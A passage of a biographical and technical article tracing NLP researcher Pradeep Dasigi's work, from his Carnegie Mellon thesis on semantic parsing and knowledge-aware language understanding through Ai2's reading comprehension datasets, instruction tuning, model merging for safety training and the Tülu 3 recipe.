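# Pradeep Dasigi: from natural language processing at Carnegie Mellon to post-training at Ai2

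## Training at Carnegie Mellon and early research, 2009–2019

Pradeep Dasigi is a researcher in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. According to his 2025 speaker profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, he is a senior research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, and works on OLMo, Ai2's series of open language models. As the field changed, he moved from building small systems around hand-made dictionaries and grammars in the 2010s to working mostly on general-purpose language models. Ai2 releases the data and code behind those models, so outsiders can check much of this later work.

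A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Post-training is all the training after that, which aims to make the model follow instructions and gain particular skills. Before working on post-training, Dasigi focused on semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a program, or "logical form", that a computer can run to get an answer. He also worked on weak supervision, which means training from final answers only, without the programs or intermediate steps that produce them.

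### The path to the doctorate

Pradeep Dasigi's earliest paper in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is a 2009 paper with Vasudeva Varma and two others on searching across languages by approximate spelling. He then published six papers with Mona Diab between 2011 and 2014. Four are about Arabic or transliterating names, including work on spelling variants in Arabic dialects and on a dialect lexicon called Tharwa. The other two, both from 2012, are about detecting opposing camps in online discussions. A 2015 paper with Jason Williams and others is about dialogue systems. dblp doesn't record degrees or employers, so these entries don't show where Dasigi was studying or working at the time.

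Dasigi wrote his doctoral thesis, *Knowledge-Aware Natural Language Understanding* (2019), at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute. In it he thanks Eduard Hovy, his adviser, and refers to "the last five years". Hovy chaired the committee, whose other members were Chris Dyer, William Cohen and Luke Zettlemoyer. Dasigi also writes that he spent a large part of his doctoral years visiting Ai2, so he already knew the institute well when he later took a job there.

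dblp dates the thesis 2022, but the document carries a 2019 copyright. A repository record, Dasigi (2022), has the later year too, which suggests that 2022 is when someone deposited the file. Dasigi very likely defended in 2019.

### What sentences leave out

The thesis starts from the observation that people omit whatever they expect their listeners to know. Dasigi argues that a language system does better when its designers supply some of that missing knowledge. He divides such a system into an encoder, which turns text into numerical features, and a reasoning component, which computes a result from them. Each gets an extra input:

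e = encode(I, Kₑ)

o = reason(e, Kᵣ)

Here I is the text, e is its encoded form, and o is the output. Kₑ is background knowledge about the world, which the first part of the thesis covers. The second part covers Kᵣ, the contextual knowledge that links the words of a question to the particular table or picture the question is about.

Dasigi accepts that a good enough model would in principle learn all this from data. But he argues that in practice labelled data are hard to get for most tasks, and that it is wasteful to have a model rediscover facts that somebody has already written down.

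### Word meanings from WordNet

His main test of background knowledge was prepositional phrase attachment, the task of deciding which word a prepositional phrase belongs to. In "She ate spaghetti with butter", "with butter" belongs to "spaghetti", while in "She ate spaghetti with chopsticks", "with chopsticks" belongs to "ate". Grammar alone does not settle this, so the reader has to know that butter is food and chopsticks are utensils.

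Neural systems represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers. Most embeddings of the time assigned one list to each spelling, so that "pool" looked the same in "He sat by the pool" and "He played a game of pool". Dasigi, Ammar and colleagues (2017), in *Ontology-Aware Token Embeddings for Prepositional Phrase Attachment*, built the embedding afresh for each occurrence. They used WordNet, a hand-made database that groups words into concepts and links each concept to more general ones. The method has four steps:

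1. The model summarises the context. It reads the words in both directions with a recurrent network, which takes in one word at a time and carries a memory along, and it uses the memory from the neighbouring word.
2. It lists the word's concepts in WordNet, with at most three senses and five more general concepts for each. One sense of "pool" leads from pond to lake to body of water.
3. It gives every concept on the list a probability, which depends on how common the sense is and how well the concept fits the context.
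4. It averages the concepts' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities.

In symbols, for a sense s and a concept s′ on its chain of generalisations (which starts with s itself):

p(s, s′) ∝ λ exp(−λ · rank(s)) × fit(s′, context)

u = Σ p(s, s′) · v(s′)

WordNet lists senses from most to least frequent, so rank(s) is 0 for the most common sense. The model learns a separate λ for each word, which sets how steeply it discounts the word's rarer senses. A small neural network computes the fit. All words that fall under a concept share its vector v(s′), so a word that never appears in the training data can still get a sensible embedding from related words. The test set included two such words, "soapsuds" and "buoyancy".

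On a standard collection with 33,359 training and 1,951 test examples, a network with ordinary embeddings chose the right attachment 84.3% of the time. Adjusting those embeddings to WordNet beforehand raised this to 84.8%. The new method reached 89.7%, passing the previous best of 88.7%. When Dasigi and colleagues switched off the weighting by context, accuracy was still 87.5%, so shared concepts alone account for more than half of the gain over ordinary embeddings. Adding the new predictions as a feature improved a full sentence parser only slightly, from 94.17% to 94.30% of all grammatical links correct.

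In his thesis, Dasigi compared the WordNet model with a version of the ordinary network that used ELMo, a 2018 method that takes a word's embedding from the internal states of a language model trained on a billion words. Both averaged 89.3% over four training runs. He stressed that the WordNet model had about 2 million parameters, against 95 million for the ELMo version, and concluded that hand-built knowledge may allow simpler models. But the tie also suggests that hand-built knowledge is not necessary, since the ELMo version did as well without it.

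Some background knowledge is not in any dictionary. For example, no WordNet entry would let a system infer that dogs do not shoot people. To capture such knowledge, Dasigi extended a 2014 paper with Hovy on detecting strange events in the news. The model represents an event by its action, agent, patient, time and place, and learns from both "weird news" and ordinary headlines. It classified 84.9% of the test events correctly, compared with 82.5% for a network that processed the whole headline as plain text. But the WordNet model also scored 84.9% and trailed only on a second measure (78.5 against 79.7), so the results give only modest support for a separate kind of implicit knowledge.

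### Right answers from wrong programs

The second half of the thesis turns to questions whose answers take several steps of calculation. Its difficulty is easiest to see in a small invented table:

| Team | Rank | Gold | Medals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Green | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| White | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Take the question "What is the total number of medals won by the team in third place?" The answer is 2. Under weak supervision the parser sees the table, the question and the 2, and has to find a program for itself. Here are two that work:

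- sum(Medals where Rank = 3) finds Green's row and reads off 2.
- count(rows where Gold = 0) finds that two teams, Green and White, won no gold.

The counting program is unrelated to the question. If White's one medal were gold, it would return 1, while the summing program would still return 2. Researchers call such programs spurious. According to Dasigi, an exhaustive search can find several hundred programs that return the right answer to a single question, most of them spurious. A parser trained on them learns to translate "third place" into "no gold medals" and fails on the next table. This is a general problem with training from checked final answers, so it also applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a much later method for language models.

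### Type constraints for questions over tables

*Neural Semantic Parsing with Type Constraints for Semi-Structured Tables* (Krishnamurthy, Dasigi and Gardner, 2017) presents a parser for WikiTableQuestions, a collection of questions about Wikipedia tables. The title page lists Dasigi at Carnegie Mellon and the other two at Ai2. Matt Gardner had earlier been a doctoral student at the same Carnegie Mellon institute as Dasigi. Jayant Krishnamurthy is the first author, and Dasigi credits him and Gardner with steering him towards semantic parsing, so the parser is best read as joint work in which Dasigi's role was second to Krishnamurthy's.

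Earlier neural parsers wrote a program one symbol at a time, as if it were a sentence, and could put a date where a set of rows belonged. The 2017 parser keeps a partial program with typed gaps. At each step it fills the leftmost gap, and the grammar allows only pieces of the right type. An entity-linking component matches words in the question to cells and columns by comparing embeddings and spellings. It also uses neighbouring cells, because questions often mention a cell without naming its column. This component lets the parser handle names that did not appear in training.

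For training, the team first ran a search that collects, for each question qᵢ and table Tᵢ, a set Lᵢ of programs with the right answer. The parser then maximises

Σᵢ log [ Σ P(ℓ | qᵢ, Tᵢ) over all programs ℓ in Lᵢ ].

This objective is the maximum marginal likelihood. It rewards the total probability that the parser assigns to the set, however that probability is divided, so a spurious program in Lᵢ counts as much as a correct one. Training therefore depends heavily on cleaning the set beforehand. The team used a method by Panupong Pasupat and Percy Liang, who had people answer the questions on fictitious, reshuffled versions of the tables, the same test as giving White a gold medal, and discarded programs that gave wrong answers on them. The team then kept the 100 shortest remaining programs per question.

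Krishnamurthy and colleagues reported that the parser answered 43.3% of the test questions correctly and that five parsers together reached 45.9%. The best earlier score was 38.7%, from a combination of 15 models. On development data (questions set aside for tuning), the full parser scored 42.7%, against 31.3% for a version that wrote symbols freely. Only 7.4% of the free version's programs failed to run, too few to explain the 11-point gap. Dasigi suggests that the free version used part of its capacity to learn the rules of the programming language, which the grammar already supplies to the full parser. Removing the spelling and neighbour features used for entity linking reduced accuracy even more, to 27.5%.

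### Iterative search

The 2017 method still relied on human annotations to weed out spurious programs. *Iterative Search for Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, a 2019 conference paper, does without them. dblp lists Dasigi as its first author, followed by Gardner, Shikhar Murty, Zettlemoyer and Hovy. The paper adds a second dataset, Natural Language Visual Reasoning (NLVR), where spurious programs are a far worse problem. Each NLVR sentence comes with four computer-made images of coloured shapes in boxes, and the only label is whether the sentence is true of each image, according to *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021). A random program is right about one image half the time, so the team accepted a program only if it was right about every image for its sentence. If wrong programs had an independent 50% chance of being right about each image, one in sixteen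 would still pass all four.

To separate good programs from lucky ones, the team wrote a short lexicon for each dataset, with fewer than 40 rules, that maps words to operations. "Total", for instance, calls for a sum. The parser then trains to minimise the expected value of a cost:

C = λS + (1 − λ)T

S counts the operations that the question requires but the program lacks. T is zero if the answer is right; otherwise it equals the largest value S could take for that question. The weight λ was about 0.2 for tables. In the medal example, the word "total" triggers one rule, so a program without a sum has S = 1. The penalty is 0 for the summing program, 0.2 for the counting program despite its correct answer, and 0.8 for a program that contains a sum but gets the answer wrong. Training can therefore favor the summing program over the counting program, which it could not do from the answer alone.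 The lexicon still misses some wrong programs, such as one that sums the medals of the team named Green. That program also has a penalty of 0, and it too would fail if the ranking changed.

The lexicon works inside a loop:

1. Search exhaustively for short programs with the right answers, and keep the 10 or 20 per question that best match the lexicon.
2. Train the parser on these with the marginal likelihood objective from 2017.
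3. Starting from that parser, train on all the questions with the cost C. The parser now looks for programs itself by beam search, which extends only the most promising partial programs.
4. Use the result to collect a new set of programs with right answers, allow them to be two steps longer, and return to step 2. Stop when accuracy on development data no longer rises.

Short programs are easier to find and, on simple sentences, more often correct. The parser uses what it learns from them to guide its search for longer programs, which would be hopeless to attempt from scratch. *Merging Weak and Active Supervision for Semantic Parsing* (2019), by another group, describes the same difficulty. Weakly supervised parsers find correct programs for simple inputs, but training stalls once the search turns up nothing new. The paper proposes asking people for extra help at that point, whereas Dasigi's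 team extended the search to longer programs.

On NLVR the loop made a large difference. The initial search found acceptable programs for 51% of the training sentences, and the parser that learned from them scored 64.0% on development data. Three rounds later the figures were 73% and 85.4%. The best evidence about lucky programs is a stricter measure, consistency, which counts a sentence only if the program is right about all its images. In a separate experiment, Dasigi trained parsers with and without the lexicon and the initial round of training on short programs:

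| Training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56.4% | 12.0% |
| Lexicon only | 73.9% | 43.6% |
| Initial training only | 77.7% | 51.1% |
| Both | 80.7% | 56.4% |

With neither aid, the parser barely beat the 56.2% accuracy that comes from always giving the more common label. The full loop reached 82.9% accuracy on the hidden test set and 64.3% consistency, the share of sentences for which it was right about every image. The previous best system, which used hand-annotated sentences, scored 82.5% and 63.9% on the same set but remained ahead on the public test set, with 84.0% accuracy against 82.4%.

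The gain on WikiTableQuestions was much smaller. The best single parser scored 44.3%, one point above the 2017 parser. The lexicon helped less there because an answer such as "2" or "Colombia" already rules out most wrong programs, while "true" rules out only half. Still, the 2019 parser reached this score without the human annotations on fictitious tables, as intended.

Dasigi and his co-authors built the system in AllenNLP, Ai2's open software library for language research. Both datasets had supplied structured information, as table cells or lists of shapes. In the last chapter of his thesis, Dasigi called ordinary paragraphs the harder case and pointed to DROP, a new set of questions that require arithmetic and counting over text. A semantic parser for such questions would first have to extract the facts from the text, and he thought it best to train extraction and parsing together.

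## Reading comprehension datasets on the AllenNLP team, 2018–2022

Dasigi was publishing from Ai2 before he finished his thesis, but the date he joined the staff is uncertain. The earliest evidence is a March 2018 paper, *AllenNLP* (Gardner, Grus and colleagues, 2018), which lists all nine authors, including Dasigi, at Ai2. He was still a doctoral student and a frequent visitor then, so the listing may reflect a visit. Two dataset papers from 2019 also list him at Ai2. He most likely took a permanent research post in 2018 or 2019, though none of these papers gives a job title. A May 2024 copy of the Allen Institute for AI's *Team* page lists him simply under "Research".

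### The AllenNLP team and its library

Ai2 formed the AllenNLP team in 2017 as a small group of researchers and engineers who published research and built software for others in the field to share. Researchers kept rewriting the same components from scratch and burying important settings deep in their code, which made results hard to repeat. The team's library, also called AllenNLP, addressed these problems by dividing a language system into standard parts, such as the part that turns words into lists of numbers and the part that reads those lists in order. A configuration file specifies which version of each part to use, so a researcher can swap one part, leave the rest alone and see what difference it makes.

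Matt Gardner, the library's original author, was Dasigi's most frequent collaborator in these years. dblp lists 13 joint works from 2017 to 2022, including a tutorial on semantic parsing. The order of names on the dataset papers suggests how Dasigi's role changed. He was third of six authors on DROP, the first of the team's datasets described below, and first author on Quoref and Qasper, with Gardner last. On IIRC, whose first author was an Ai2 intern, Dasigi was listed last, as the senior researcher who guided the work usually is.

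### Questions that word matching cannot answer

In a reading comprehension task, a system answers questions about a passage. By 2019 systems had matched human scores on the best-known collection, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), but researchers kept finding that small changes to the input made them fail. This is partly because people who write questions while looking at the answer tend to reuse the words around it. A system can then find the sentence most similar to the question and copy a phrase of the right kind.

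Dasigi and his co-authors tried to prevent this by running a reading comprehension model in the background while paid crowd workers wrote questions. The workers could submit only questions that the model got wrong. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used BiDAF, and *Quoref* (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used BERT, a stronger model that they had trained on SQuAD.

For the later datasets, people instead wrote questions without seeing the answers. For *IIRC* (Ferguson, Gardner and colleagues, 2020), workers read a Wikipedia paragraph and asked about things they expected to find on the linked pages, which they could not open. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) introduced Qasper. Its questions came from people who regularly read natural language processing research and saw only a paper's title and abstract.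 Other people then answered the questions from the full text.

| Dataset | Questions | Best score at release | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (2019) | 96,567 | 47.0 | 96.4 |
| Quoref (2019) | 24,354 | 70.5 | 93.4 |
| IIRC (2020) | 13,441 | 31.1 | 88.4 |
| Qasper (2021) | 5,049 | 33.6 | at least 60.9 |

The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

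P is the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the system produced. If the answer is "John Kasay" and the system returns "kicker John Kasay", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on the scale used here. In DROP and IIRC, an answer with a wrong number scores zero, regardless of its other words.

The human scores are not comparable across rows. For DROP and Quoref, the authors answered a sample of the test questions themselves. The Qasper score measures how closely the hired annotators' answers matched one another, which gives a lower figure because two people can word a correct answer differently.

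### DROP: counting, sorting and arithmetic

The DROP team looked for Wikipedia passages full of events and numbers, mainly summaries of American football games and articles about history. They collected about 7,000 passages and spent about $60,000 on crowd workers. One passage describes a game in which Matt Prater of Denver kicks a 43-yard field goal and John Kasay of Carolina kicks three, from 39, 44 and 42 yards. The question is "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?" A reader can solve it like this:

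1. Find every field goal in the passage. There are four.
2. Match each one to its kicker, which gives Prater one and Kasay three.
3. Compare the totals and return the name with the larger one, John Kasay.

BiDAF answered "Matt Prater". It had found a kicker and a field goal but had no means of counting.

Dua and colleagues first tried the 2017 table parser, running it on tables generated automatically from each paragraph. It reached at most 11.5 F1. In a sample of 60 questions, only a quarter of the tables contained the information needed for the answer, and the search found a program that matched the question's meaning for only eight questions. This supports the view in Dasigi's thesis that extraction from text and parsing should not be separate stages.

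Their own model, NAQANet, leaves most of the work to a neural network and hands over only the final sum. It chooses among four kinds of answer: a phrase from the passage, a phrase from the question, a count from 0 to 9, or an arithmetic expression. For an expression, the network gives each number nᵢ in the passage a sign sᵢ, and ordinary code adds up the result:

answer = Σ sᵢnᵢ, where sᵢ is +1, −1 or 0

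One DROP question asks how much a painting's $16.3 million sale price exceeded its $12 million estimate. The right signs, +1 for 16.3, −1 for 12 and 0 for every other number, give $4.3 million. Because DROP supplies only final answers, the team trained NAQANet with the 2017 parser's marginal likelihood objective, which brings back the problem of spurious programs.

NAQANet scored 47.0, well above the 32.7 of BERT, the best existing system. Nearly all of the gain came from arithmetic and counting. On development questions with numerical answers, about 62% of the total, NAQANet scored 44.2 and BERT 14.8. BERT did better on questions whose answer was a single phrase, scoring 70.1 to NAQANet's 64.6.

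### Quoref: who or what a phrase refers to

Quoref tests coreference, the relation between different expressions for the same thing. In one film plot, a group keeps a toucan nicknamed "Amigo". When the authorities come for "the bird", Liz hides "him" in her dress. To say who is hidden in the dress, a reader has to connect the toucan, the nickname, "the bird" and "him". About 40% of the paragraphs are film plots, because their many characters made hard questions easier to write.

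Dasigi and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and judged that 78 required resolving such a reference. The others could be answered more easily. For example, if a paragraph names only one city, a system can answer "Which city was bombed?" by finding a city name. The best model at release, XLNet, came much closer to human performance than any model did on the other three datasets, but that alone does not show how much coreference it had learned.

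### IIRC and Qasper: information that is somewhere else

An IIRC paragraph about the poet Wilhelm Müller names four battles in which he fought. To answer a question about which of them had the most casualties, a system has to identify what information is missing, choose the right links, find the relevant passages on the pages for the individual battles, and compare the figures. For 30% of the dataset's questions, it has to determine that the answer is not available. The question writers made these unanswerable by accident, because they guessed wrong about what the linked pages would contain.

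Ferguson and colleagues split the task into choosing links, choosing passages and answering. Given the correct links, their system improved only from 31.1 to 32.5 F1, but given the correct passages as well, it reached 70.3. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the right part of a page. Ansong Ni, Gardner and Dasigi worked on this problem in *Mitigating False-Negative Contexts in Multi-document Question Answering with Retrieval Marginalization* (2021). Several passages can support the same answer, but annotators usually mark only one, so ordinary training penalises a system for finding another. Their system instead summed over possible sets of passages during training, which contributed 5.5 points and raised the best IIRC score to 50.5.

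IIRC also makes the task easier by including only questions that need outside information, so a system never has to decide whether to look for any. When Ferguson and colleagues added questions from SQuAD and DROP, which need no outside page, to the training data, the score on IIRC's development questions fell from 35.6 to 28.0. They recommended testing on such a mixture.

Qasper questions require a similar search inside one long document. The 25 question writers chose papers that interested them, and 94% of the abstracts were new to the person reading them. A separate group of 51 people wrote the answers and marked the supporting paragraphs, figures or tables. They first took tutorials and a qualifying exam on CrowdAQ, an open data-collection platform that Dasigi and Gardner had helped build. In a sample of 200 questions, two thirds made sense only for the paper they were written about, so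 a standard form with boxes for "dataset" and "method" would not have covered them.

Dasigi and colleagues used a model that could take in 16,000 tokens, enough for 99% of the papers. The full text helped less than one might expect. The best version given the whole paper scored 33.6 F1, while a version given only the question scored 22.5, mostly by guessing well on yes/no and unanswerable questions. As with IIRC, the main obstacle was finding the evidence. A larger model given the correct paragraphs scored 67.2 on answers copied from the text, above the 58.9 measured for people.

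### Accidental patterns

A low score at release doesn't prove that a dataset tests what its makers intended, and a high score later is even weaker evidence. Datasets written by crowd workers contain accidental patterns, which researchers call annotation artifacts. In DROP, 2 is the most common answer to questions that begin "How many", and questions about which event came first tend to follow the order of the paragraph. A model can learn these patterns and score well on the official test because the test questions contain them too.

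Quoref also contains biases. Dasigi and colleagues found that the answer was the first or most frequently mentioned name in the paragraph for 51% of the development questions BERT answered correctly, compared with 12% of those it got wrong. A model that saw the paragraph but not the question still scored about 29 F1. For *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), an annotator wrote new questions designed to contain fewer biases, and the scores of leading Quoref models dropped considerably. High Quoref scores are therefore weak evidence of coreference reasoning. Training on conventional coreference data helped two of the leading models on the new questions.

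Live screening does not solve this, because it removes only the questions that one particular model can answer. The remaining questions may exploit that model's weaknesses while leaving other shortcuts open. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) said they kept models out of the process because of the risk of such bias. They cited DROP and Quoref as earlier examples of live screening, which several of them, including Dasigi, had used.

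### Contrast sets

Their alternative was to change an existing test question slightly so that the correct answer changes too. In one Quoref passage, the agent Matt Helm must stop the villain Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". The question is who is armed, and the answer is Helm. In the altered passage, Helm must stop Tung-Tze "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", and the answer becomes Tung-Tze. The names and most of the words are the same, so a model that just picks the main character gets one version right and the other wrong.

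Formally, let x be a test example and d a measure of how much two examples differ. A contrast set C(x) is a sample of altered examples x′ with their correct answers y′, all within a small distance ε of the original:

C(x) ⊂ {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

A model is consistent on the set only if it answers every example correctly. No satisfactory formula exists for measuring how much a language example has changed, so the team relied on experts to judge what counts as a small change. They recommended that a dataset's own authors make these judgments, since the authors know which abilities it should test. One person could produce around 1,000 examples in about a week, though the effort varied greatly between datasets.

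Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, including DROP and Quoref. Models did significantly worse on them than on the original tests, by up to 25%, even though the changed examples were not designed to fool a particular model. Failing a contrast set is more informative than passing one, because the set covers only a few of the possible changes, so passing cannot confirm that a model has the ability being tested. According to the paper, Gardner led the project and the other 25 authors are listed alphabetically, so Dasigi's position in the list doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

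### Changing the training data

Besides contrast sets, which reveal shortcuts without changing the model, Dasigi worked on training methods that make shortcuts less useful. In *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension* (2021), Dua, Dasigi and colleagues observed that ordinary training treats all the questions about a passage as unrelated. They grouped closely related questions and answers into "bundles", either found in existing data or made by automatic rules, and added training objectives that compare the scores within each bundle. If the football passage came with a second question about who kicked the fewest field goals, the model would have to score "John Kasay" higher for "most" than for "fewest", so it could not ignore the word that differs. Accuracy rose by up to nine percentage points on two other reading comprehension datasets, HotpotQA and ROPES.

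A 2022 study replaced the training data altogether. Its subject was natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, a standard collection for this task, the word "sleeping" is common in contradictions and almost absent from sentences that follow from their partner, so a model can often guess the label from that one word. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, with Dasigi as last author, proceeded in three steps:

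1. Train a language model to generate new sentence pairs that fit a given label.
2. Filter out pairs that contribute to a spurious link between a label and a feature irrelevant to the task.
3. Train an ordinary model on what is left.

The filter measures such links with z-statistics, which compare how often a feature occurs with a label against what chance would produce. The standard form is

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

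where n is the number of examples with the feature, p is the share of them with the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. With three equally common labels, p₀ is 1/3. If a word appeared in 100 examples and 60 of them were contradictions, z would be about 5.7, far too high for a coincidence.

Wu and colleagues made new versions of SNLI and a similar dataset, MNLI. On a large group of tests designed to defeat shortcuts, models trained on the new versions did better in every setting than models trained on the originals. The method matched or beat earlier remedies on most of these tests. Combined with one of those remedies, it set new best results on SNLI-hard and MNLI-hard, versions of the two datasets' tests meant to exclude easy cases. The approach is easy to adopt because it needs no change to the model. But the filter can remove only the patterns that its designers choose to measure,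 and Wu and colleagues did not try it on reading comprehension.

### Later scores on DROP

Ai2 still used DROP to evaluate Tülu 3, its post-training recipe from November 2024. Tülu 3 70B scored 74.3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 77.0. Both were far above the 47.0 that NAQANet scored in 2019, but about 20 points below the human estimate. These results are two years old, so they are a poor guide to how the strongest current models would do.

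## The move to instruction tuning and Tülu 3, 2022–2024

Up to 2022, Dasigi mostly worked on one task at a time, such as answering questions about tables or paragraphs. From late 2022, he worked increasingly on models that carry out many tasks from written instructions. A base model gains this ability through instruction tuning, also called supervised finetuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to produce those responses.

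### Choosing training data by similarity

By 2022 researchers had gathered many older language datasets into large pools and attached a written instruction to each example. Training on such a pool let a model attempt tasks it had never seen. Ivison, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Finetuning Using Cross-Task Nearest Neighbors*, with Dasigi as last author, tested whether a developer who cares about one task needs the whole pool. They started from a problem that Dasigi had raised in his thesis, the cost of labelled examples. Their method uses only unlabelled ones, such as questions without answers:

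1. Run every example in the pool through a language model's encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers.
2. Do the same with up to 1,000 unlabelled examples of the target task.
3. For each of these, retrieve the 500 most similar examples from the pool, then combine the results and drop duplicates.
4. Finetune a fresh copy of the language model on the retrieved examples, which come with the answers from their own tasks.

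If Q is the set of unlabelled examples and Nₖ(q) is the set of the k pool examples nearest to q, the training set is

R = ⋃ Nₖ(q) over all q in Q.

The retrieved subset R never exceeded 2% of the pool, P3, a public collection of about 100 million examples. Ivison and colleagues compared their models with T0-3B, a general model of the same size that had trained on about 10% of P3 because its makers capped the number of examples per dataset. Across 14 target datasets, the models trained on retrieved data averaged 51.3, compared with 46.5 for T0-3B. They also scored higher on two targets from Dasigi's earlier work, with 31.0 against 27.4 on DROP and 28.5 against 19.9 on the Qasper task of identifying which paragraphs contain the evidence.

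Ivison and colleagues suggested that unrelated tasks interfere when a model trains on all of them together. But similarity explains only part of the gain. A random sample of the same size, drawn evenly across the pool's tasks, gave an average of 50.4, less than a point below the retrieved data. Retrieval helped more on DROP and Qasper, where it beat the random sample by 3.4 and 5.3 points.

The savings depend on how much labelling costs. For the Qasper evidence task, a labelled example cost 3.25 times as much as an unlabelled one. At equal budgets, retrieval did better than ordinary finetuning when the money covered up to about 1,000 labelled examples, but worse when it covered several thousand. The method also produces a separate model for each task, and developers have to know the task in advance.

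### Twelve datasets and the first Tülu

A general assistant has no single target task, so its training data has to cover many skills. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), which lists Dasigi third of eleven authors, compared 12 public instruction datasets. People wrote some of them from scratch, while others reused older language tasks or contained responses from OpenAI's models. The team trained base models of 6.7 to 65 billion parameters, mostly Meta's Llama models, on this data and tested them on knowledge, reasoning, coding, multilingual question answering, safety and open-ended requests.

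These are some of the results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training data | Knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Languages (TyDiQA) | Code | Open-ended requests | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – | – |
| CoT (worked reasoning) | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
| Flan V2 (older language tasks) | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 29.8 |
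| ShareGPT (chatbot conversations) | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
| Mix of seven datasets | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

No dataset was best on every test, and several made the base model worse on at least one. Training on ShareGPT produced the best answers to open-ended requests but lowered the model's TyDiQA score by almost 13 points. The mix had the highest average, although it came first on only two of the six tests. Wang and colleagues trained Llama models on this mix and named them Tülu, after a hybrid camel.

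The base model mattered at least as much as the data. Four base models of about 7 billion parameters, trained on the same data mix, averaged between 22.2 and 45.7. The largest Tülu model, at 65 billion parameters, averaged 56.7, compared with 72.3 for ChatGPT and 86.9 for GPT-4. Some developers had by then claimed that open models matched ChatGPT, usually based on a few tests judged by another model. Wang and colleagues found a reason to distrust such judgments when they had GPT-4 compare responses to open-ended requests, because a model's win rate correlated strongly (0.96) with the number of unique tokens in its responses.

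Tülu 2 followed in November 2023, with Dasigi among its eleven authors. Nathan Lambert, who had joined Ai2 that October, describes it in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* as the first public 70-billion-parameter model to make good use of DPO, a training method explained below.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Adding a skill to a finished model is awkward. Further training on the new data is cheap but makes the model forget older skills. Retraining from the base model on old and new data together avoids this, but it costs far more and requires the old data, which many developers do not release. Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Merge to Learn*, again with Dasigi as last author, tested a third way, which is to train the new skill separately and then add the resulting change to the finished model's weights:

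τ = θ_D − θ_pre

θ_final = θ_G + ωτ

Here θ_pre stands for the base model's weights, θ_D for its weights after training on the new skill alone, and θ_G for the general model's weights. The number ω sets how much of the change τ to add. If there is no spare data for tuning ω, Morrison and colleagues recommend dividing the size of the new skill's dataset by the size of the general one. Their safety set had 66,161 examples and their general set 275,464, so ω would be about 0.24.

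Safety is a hard case because it can conflict with being helpful. Every example in the safety set paired a potentially dangerous prompt with a refusal, so a model could learn to refuse anything that merely looks dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer program. The team therefore measured two things: how safely the model handled harmful prompts, and how often it complied with harmless prompts that resemble them. The general model complied with 99.2% of the harmless ones before any safety training. The table shows the relative change from that model:

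| Method | Safety score | Compliance with safe prompts | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | +98.9% | −85.1% | 1,551 |
| Retraining | +87.2% | −39.9% | 12,311 |
| Merging | +72.6% | −6.5% | 517 |

Merging preserved nearly all of the model's compliance with safe prompts and took about 4% of the compute needed for retraining, but it improved safety the least. It also worked less well when adding several skills at once. After the team merged in science, coding and safety, the model complied with 93.2% of safe prompts, compared with 37.2% for a retrained model. But its safety score was 84.0, compared with 95.0, and its science score fell slightly below where it had started, probably because the coding and safety changes interfered with each other. All these experiments used one small base model, Llama 2 7B, without preference tuning or reinforcement learning, so they don't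 show how well merging would work in a longer training recipe.

Another 2024 paper, *The Art of Saying No* by Faeze Brahman, Dasigi and others, dealt with training data for refusals. It sorts the requests that a model should not simply carry out into five groups: unsafe, incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate, and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used 10,983 prompts from this work in *Tülu 3*, Ai2's next recipe. They found that contrastive prompts, which a model should answer but which resemble ones it should refuse, helped keep the model from refusing safe requests.

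For Tülu 3, the team put its safety data into one large training mix instead of merging in a separate safety model. Removing that data lowered the 8B model's safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and left most other scores roughly unchanged.

### Who did what on Tülu 3

Lambert writes on Interconnects that he began "rounding everyone up" for a large post-training project in the summer of 2024. The goal was to post-train Meta's Llama 3 base model better than Meta had. Ai2 released Tülu 3 that November, with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and later added a model of 405 billion.

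The paper's list of author contributions credits Dasigi with work on evaluation and removing test questions from training data, with managing communications, legal matters and the release, and with mentoring. It does not list him among the people who developed the models through SFT, preference tuning or reinforcement learning. The list gives only primary roles, and Lambert and colleagues note that it cannot capture every contribution. Still, Dasigi's clearest contribution to Tülu 3 was to its evaluation, and the training methods were mainly other people's work.

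### The recipe

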